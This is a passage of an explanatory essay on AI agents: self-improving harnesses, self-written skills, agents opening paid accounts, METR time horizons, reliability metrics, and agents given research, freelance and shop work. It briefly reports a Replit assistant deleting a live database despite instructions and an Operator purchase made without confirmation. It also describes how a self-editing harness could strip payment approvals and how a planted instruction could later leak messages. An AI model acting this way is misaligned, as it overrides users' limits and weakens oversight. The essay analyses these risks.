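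Most of the tools were modest. One searched code while skipping irrelevant folders and stopped after 20 matches, which a shell command can also do with a long string of options. An editing tool warned the model when the text it wanted to replace wasn't in the file, whereas the standard command reports success even though it changes nothing. Xia and colleagues' agent discarded its tools after each problem, though the researchers suggest saving the useful ones as skills.

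In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite its own harness while the model stayed fixed. They began with one coding agent that had a shell and a crude file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, which studied logs of its own test runs, proposed one change and coded it. The system then ran the new version on a coding test and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. When choosing which version to change next, it favoured those with high scores and few descendants but could pick any in the archive, because a change that lowers the score may make later improvements possible.

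The best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, while the original solved 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included an editor that replaces a piece of text instead of the whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress tapered off early, which is some evidence that better agents also make better modifications.

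Choosing the best of many versions by their test scores can produce an agent that does well only on that test. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running the agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9% of tasks, about twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

When a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was swapped in, it solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. Anyone who had tested it only in the original harness would have concluded that it was no better than its predecessor.

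I wouldn't extrapolate from the 30-point gain, though.

A single run took about two weeks and, according to Xia and colleagues, cost around $22,000. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solves 70.6% of the full problem set with a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. The evolved harness was tested on a different sample, but a better model seems to have made much of it unnecessary.

### Whether self-written skills help

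Coding tests reward agents for working code, and skills for other kinds of work are harder to get right. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 automatically checked tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before starting the task. All three did worse than with no skills: Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.1 percentage points, GPT-5.5 by 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort they needed for the task on writing skills, and some followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, which used different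 tasks and agents. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed a benefit.

This test is rather unfavourable to tool-writing. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes each skill for one task and uses it immediately, so the test doesn't measure the value of a reusable library. The agent also writes the skill before trying the task, whereas Voyager saved only programs that had passed its check.

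Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the missing trial and error in *Skill∞*. Their agent drafts a skill, studies runs that use it, and revises it, while a separate reviewer rejects changes that do nothing. They tested GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills used | All tasks | Natural science | Cybersecurity | Finance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
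| Agent's own, untested | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Written by people | 56.4% | 67.1% | 68.6% | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Agent's own, revised after testing | 60.7% | 57.1% | 51.4% | 26.7% | 92.0% |

The agent's overall lead over people is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, while Tao and colleagues' agent developed a separate skill for each task using feedback from automatic checks. People's skills were also well ahead in natural science, cybersecurity and finance, perhaps because those tasks depend on knowledge that an agent can't easily find by trial and error. The mathematics figure is based on only five tasks.

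Still, testing turned a small loss into a 15-point gain with the same model, so it is no longer safe to conclude that agents can't write useful skills. The method needs a reliable automatic check, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Software has many such checks, but no script can determine whether an email to Priya was tactful. Each skill also took about 8.7 million input tokens to develop, so developing one makes sense only for a job that comes up often.

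A library can also become too large to use well. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the gains from skills shrank substantially when agents had to choose the skills themselves, including from a collection of 34,000.

### New competence without new access

A program that an agent writes runs on the same machine, with the same logins, as the commands it replaces. A saved script might move forty meetings in a few seconds, but it would still fail on a meeting that only a colleague has permission to move. Writing the script makes the agent more competent, but it gains new access only through a new login, connection or permission.

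In Voyager, for example, Wang and colleagues supplied a fixed set of basic commands for controlling the Minecraft character, and every program in the agent's library was built from them. When GPT-4 wrote a program that called a command that didn't exist, the program crashed. The library made the agent much better at Minecraft but didn't let it do anything outside the game.

Even so, competence can matter a lot in practice. Xia and colleagues stopped their agent after 250 steps or $3 per problem, and most products have a limit of this kind. If a tool does ten steps' work in one, the agent can finish some jobs within the limit that it would otherwise have abandoned.

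An agent that edits its own harness needs more care, because in many products the harness also enforces the permissions. If the agent can rewrite the code that requires approval for payments, it can remove that requirement. Zhang and colleagues kept their limits outside the editable code. They ran the agent in a sandbox with restricted network access, and it couldn't change the procedure for choosing which versions to develop.

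Stein argues that agents expand the action space without human effort when they create their own tools. This is true when one agent builds a tool for another. AI tools already help write most new public MCP servers. A coding agent could write one for a calendar, and a chat agent with no shell could then use it to move meetings. But someone would still have to give the server a login to the calendar.

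Increasingly, agents may open the accounts they need themselves. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced that agents could open accounts with it on a user's behalf. The agent can start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and obtain an API token, a key that lets software use the account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reports that nobody has to visit a dashboard, copy the token or type in a card number. An agent can start a job with no access to Cloudflare and finish it with a working website and the credentials to change it.

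The access still comes from people, but the user lets the agent acquire it within a budget and can't list in advance every account the agent will hold. The user has to accept the terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*. PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* reports that the payment company Stripe, which developed the system with Cloudflare, withholds the card number from the agent and by default caps spending at $100 a month with any one provider. An agent with accounts at ten providers could therefore spend $1,000 a month.

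An agent could also use one account to open others. A domain can have its own email addresses, and many websites require little more than an email address to sign up. Those accounts would be outside Stripe's system and its cap, although the websites could still block the agent.

An agent may keep using a saved tool after its access has changed. A script written in January, when the agent could only read a calendar, may run in March with a login that can also send email. If the agent wrote the script after reading a hostile web page, the script could contain a planted instruction that was harmless in January but leaks messages in March. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review what skills do before deploying them, since an agent may activate one without asking. A review in January would have to anticipate which logins the agent would have in March.

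## How long agents can work and how often they fail

An agent can have every tool and login a job requires and still fail to finish it. Longer jobs give it more chances to go wrong, so researchers estimate how long a task can get before failure becomes likely. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

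*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or run all night and produce nothing.

METR first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. In one task, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the tester speeds up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. Testers earned extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one tester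 needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR then gives the same tasks to a model, plots its successes and failures against task length, and fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 12 minutes.

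The formula uses the logarithm of time, so it treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of their apparent progress in those years required little improvement in ability. Their progress since then has been on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster with length.

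### From two seconds to the end of the test

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Released 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
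| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In a blog post accompanying the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR staff estimated that agents' time horizon had doubled around every seven months over the previous six years. They were fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. A horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

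Individual estimates are less stable than the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide, so this is limited evidence that the estimates are stable.

By early 2026 the best models were also completing most of the test tasks, which made their 50% horizons hard to estimate because a few very long tasks determined where the curve crossed 50%. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Small statistical choices began to matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by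 up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The January figures in the table predate that correction. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the January suite.

The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reran METR's calculations without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical workers by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting the testers who failed would raise horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

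METR may have had stronger testers on its harder tasks, which could bias the trend as well. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than an average tester would need, and the horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded with a new suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The suite adds much longer tasks, and some open-ended ones that software can't mark.

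The trend continued on longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the report, the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. That rate fits the older figures reasonably well, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September takes a doubling every four months.

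Faisal gives no error bars for the work-week estimate, but they should be wide. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and if someone estimates 40 hours for a task that really takes 20, a model that completes it gets twice the credit it should. An error of the size ErnestScribbler considers would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours is well beyond what any model could do at the start of the year.

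Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve somewhat on the design task. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the researchers finding none of the evaluations useful. Perhaps the bar was competent work, and METR's researchers wanted more than that before using a design.

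Training probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of task. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress on work with less checkable answers may not have sped up in the same way. If this explanation is right, models will keep lagging on judgment tasks until developers find a good way to reward judgment. A handful of judgment tasks is too few to show how fast the gap is closing.

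Inside companies, too, agents seem to perform worse than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents have a 46% success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to extrapolating METR's horizons to real work at all.

### Small errors over many steps

If errors are independent and go uncorrected, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Its chance of finishing without an error drops below one half at the fourteenth step, or at the twenty-eighth if it gets 97.5% of its steps right.

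Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job an agent can manage, and under these assumptions a horizon that doubles every four months needs an error rate that halves every four months. Improving from 95% to 97.5% success per step halves the error rate but adds only two and a half points to the score on a test of single steps, which is one reason time horizons can grow quickly while scores on short tests hardly change.

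Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, applied this reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

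P(success) = 2^(−t/T50)

A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. Solving 2^(−t/T50) = 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 90% horizon of about 6 hours, but a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes.

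### A constant failure rate against METR's figures

Under the constant failure rate in Ord's model, the 80% horizon has to be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every AI model. METR fits a separate slope for each AI model, so its 80% horizon can be any fraction of the 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, collected the pairs for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's from February 2026, before the statistical correction.

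| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 0.07 |

All three ratios are below 0.32. The last one depends on a very uncertain 50% horizon, but if that horizon were 12 hours and the other horizon stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.09. Real agents fail more often than Ord's model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and less often on longer ones. For a task four times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR's formula gives it a 24% chance of success, using the slope implied by its two horizons, while Ord's formula gives it 6%.

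Error recovery could produce this pattern. An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of steps, but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, has an effective error rate of 1%. Its chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. An agent that reviews its work at the end can also catch errors from any point in the job, so extra steps reduce its chance of success less than the formula predicts. Recovery only works for mistakes that can be undone. The calendar agent can move a meeting back to Thursday, but it can't unsend an email to Priya. Agents also put little effort into repairs in the OSWorld 2.0 tests.

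The same pattern can appear even if the agent never fixes its mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are easy, with a 1% error rate per step, and half are hard, with 9%. The average is still 5%, but the agent completes about 48% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%, and 18% of 100-step jobs instead of 0.6%. Nearly all the long jobs it completes are easy ones. Inaccurate human times would also flatten the curve, because some tasks that METR lists as long would really be short. The ratios are therefore good evidence against a single constant failure rate, but only weak evidence that agents have learned to fix their mistakes.

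For someone deciding which tasks to give an agent, the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons matters more than the explanation. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours in Ord's model, 7 hours with GPT-5's ratio, and less than 3 hours with Claude Opus 4.6's ratio.

### Reliability and accuracy

Two agents that each complete half of their tasks can be very different to work with. If one completes the same half every time, its user soon learns what to give it. The user of an agent with an even chance on every task never knows what to expect. Neither accuracy nor a 50% time horizon can distinguish the two.

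Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They defined twelve measures in four groups, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where regulators want to know how a system fails as well as how often.

Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. To score outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results across tasks. In the example above, the agent that always completes the same half of the tasks scores 1, and the one with an even chance on every task scores 0. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64.

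Robustness is accuracy after something changes, divided by accuracy in normal conditions. The researchers make tools time out, reorder the fields in a database's reply, or reword the request. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the score is 0.75.

A predictable agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and it reports higher confidence on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. A user could let such an agent act alone when its confidence is high and check its work when it is low.

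Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, combining how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks still gets a safety score of 0.99 under their formula. They cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without its user's confirmation.

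Researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose noticeably, but overall reliability hardly improved. The leading developers' models had similar results, so the problem doesn't seem specific to any one company. Consistency and predictability needed the most work.

The comparison may overstate how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The researchers describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes, and that score can fall as the agent improves to middling accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81. Part of the lag could therefore come from models passing through the middle of the accuracy range, and consistency may improve quickly once they are right nearly all the time. The paper also appeared in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

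The lag is consistent with METR's trend, because time horizons can grow when agents fail less often, even if the remaining failures are as hard to predict as before. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study, welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

### Longer tasks and open-ended action

A longer horizon is evidence only about the model's own capability, because METR's agents already have the tools and access that their tasks require.

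Within that limit, the growth is relevant to open-ended action. Nobody can list every step of a week's work in advance, so an agent that completes it must set many intermediate goals, drop some of them and notice when the plan has failed. An agent that could manage only five-minute tasks would have little use for the freedom to set its own goals and change its plans. People who expect agents to keep doing only errands have to explain why a model that can finish a week of programming would not eventually manage a week of other work.

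METR's longest tasks come with a clear definition of success, and Understanding AI points out that they are well defined and self-contained. Much of the difficulty of a week in an office is finding out what people want, remembering what they said last month, and deciding which problem deserves attention. When METR asked models to decide for themselves what would make a useful evaluation, the models did badly. METR's time horizon mostly measures how well models set intermediate goals on the way to a fixed target, which is a different skill from choosing a worthwhile target.

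The horizon also leaves out the time needed to check the agent's work. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes 5 hours. The person spends 5 hours checking and has a 50% chance of still having to do the job. The expected total is 25 hours, so the agent saves 15. If checking takes 25 hours, the expected total is 45, and the person would do better without the agent. Programs often come with tests that make them quick to check, but a research plan may take nearly as long to judge as to write.

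That calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is usually true of writing a draft but often false of making a payment or deleting a file. The agent has to be right before it takes actions like these, and even a 99% success rate means one bad payment in every hundred.

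## Research, business and freelance projects given to agents

Most of METR's tasks have a clear definition of success, but plenty of work doesn't. A client decides whether a logo is good enough, and a research group can spend months finding out that it asked the wrong question. Several organisations have given agents work like this, with results ranging from losses at a small shop to freelance work that a client would have paid for.

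### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents real work, so the company can measure how the agents do on tasks that weren't designed as tests. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that, by its own estimates, agents working without human help succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. It estimated that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

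Success varied widely by type of work. The figures below for technical questions and training environments come from a press account of the report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
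| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October figures for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

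OpenAI's researchers keep using more agents, even though the agents fail half the time. By OpenAI's count, the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. iXBT reports a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's people or 30% of its computing power. These researchers don't pay for the agents themselves and may be unusually keen on their employer's product. But they also lose little from a failure when bad results are easy to recognise, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once.

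People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which discusses an earlier OpenAI report covering January to August, says agents rarely did high-level planning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another still trusted their own judgment of ideas over the agents', but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

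### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data like OpenAI's contradict the benchmark horizons and the forecasts built on them. He calculates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. At Google, which published a similar chart, the figure is about 9 minutes. From benchmark scores, he estimates horizons at the same success rate of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). He also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

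In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart to argue against a critic who predicted "very short timelines" by extrapolating METR's time horizons and other benchmarks.

Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the code may do the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google measured their tasks by specialists' speed, correcting by the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. At one doubling every four months, real work would then be seven or eight months behind the benchmarks, instead of 20 months or more. Ten is the top of the range, though, so the true gap is probably in between.

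The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. OpenAI warns that some of its agents' improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate. Success rates rise without a better model if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent and stop delegating the rest. Researchers may also give a new model harder work than they trusted to the old one, which would hide some of its progress. Nobody can tell from the published rates which effect is larger.

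The remaining disagreement is about the trend, which depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If METR's curve is fitted to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, taking the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

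This calculation is crude, because it uses two points for each month and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in the data. But it suggests how both sides could be partly right. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but hardly better at the short ones that a person would like to hand over without checking. A researcher running four agents gains a lot from this progress, but someone who wants to let an agent pay bills unattended needs it to improve on short tasks.

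### Six days on a research question

OpenAI's tasks are pieces of projects that people planned, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other required a detector that warns when the data going into a model that works with tables has changed in character.

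Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics chips, its own computer and the open web. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to grant a one-day extension (included in the six), and to ask for a rewrite because the first drafts were unreadable. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One paper got 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other got 1, a strong reject.

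The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and close to the authors' early ideas.

The work went wrong when those hypotheses failed an early test. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

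A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each draft, as did several outside AI tools. Over about fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.

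To check whether their harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper had nearly all the same weaknesses as the first agent's. However, the new agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while the first had relied mostly on artificial changes.

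Two papers support only limited conclusions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions their own way. The study's core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No person tried to answer either question in six days. The original researchers took months, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit. The study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents fell well short of a very high bar, but much weaker evidence about how they handle routine research.

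In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate doesn't measure whether the projects succeed. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and AI ratings can be too lenient. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Lenient ratings could inflate the 26%, but they can't easily explain the rise unless the raters became more lenient between February and August.

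Outsiders have partly examined whether this work speeds Anthropic up. According to Naam, METR reviewed the company's internal data and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of its recent acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so other researchers can't check which account is more accurate.

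### Freelance projects

The client who pays for freelance work is a natural judge of it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, sound effects, product designs and small games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

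An agent gets the original brief and the client's files, and works without human help. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they spent only about 11 minutes on each evaluation. That is enough time to notice a missing file, but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a floor plan.

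When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. These were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper jobs. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in nearly half of the deliverables and missing pieces in more than a third. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes, and another drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

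The top score grew about sixfold over the next nine months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, both give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The Center paired the new models with a stronger harness, so the models themselves account for only part of the increase.

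Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score wouldn't mean agents could replace freelancers, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve working in a team or talking to the client, which makes the index easier than real freelancing. It may be harder in one respect, since the agent can't show anyone a draft and ask what to change.

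### A shop and a software port

In Project Vend, an experiment with the company Andon Labs, Anthropic gave a Claude model the even looser goal of making a profit from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people filled the shelves. The shop's accounts showed how well it did.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The shop's balance fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and staff repeatedly persuaded it to give discounts.

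Anthropic described the second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, added tools for tracking customers and costs, and given the shopkeeper a second agent as its manager. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before it quoted anything to a customer. The manager helped less, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

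People could still easily talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract for future delivery of onions at a fixed price until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Its customers were mostly Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it. An ordinary shop might be easier to run for that reason, but it would not have engineers available to redesign the agent.

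Agents did far better on a large software job in July 2026, when they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervised the port, which came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone can read, so the engineer had to rely mainly on automatic checks.

A port suits such checks unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of mistake before the code runs, and programmers can compare the two versions on the same inputs. However, the number of lines measures only the volume of work, and a translation can behave correctly but be hard to maintain. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so it has an interest in the port looking good.

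### Whether automatic checks explain the difference

Agents could produce a half-million-line Rust port but not two acceptable research papers. One explanation is that software could check the port but not the papers. Some other evidence fits this explanation. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar setup using Claude Opus 4.6 built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where outcomes are checkable, has a top pass rate of 45.9%, almost three times the best score on the Remote Labor Index. That comparison is weak because the tasks are different and the top-ranked models are newer.

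Other results fit less well with the idea that agents do better on work that can be checked automatically. Code is among the easiest work to check this way, yet OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models, compared with 72% of technical questions. Task length may explain some of the gap, since answering a question is presumably quicker. The first shopkeeper also lost money, even though profit is easy to calculate.

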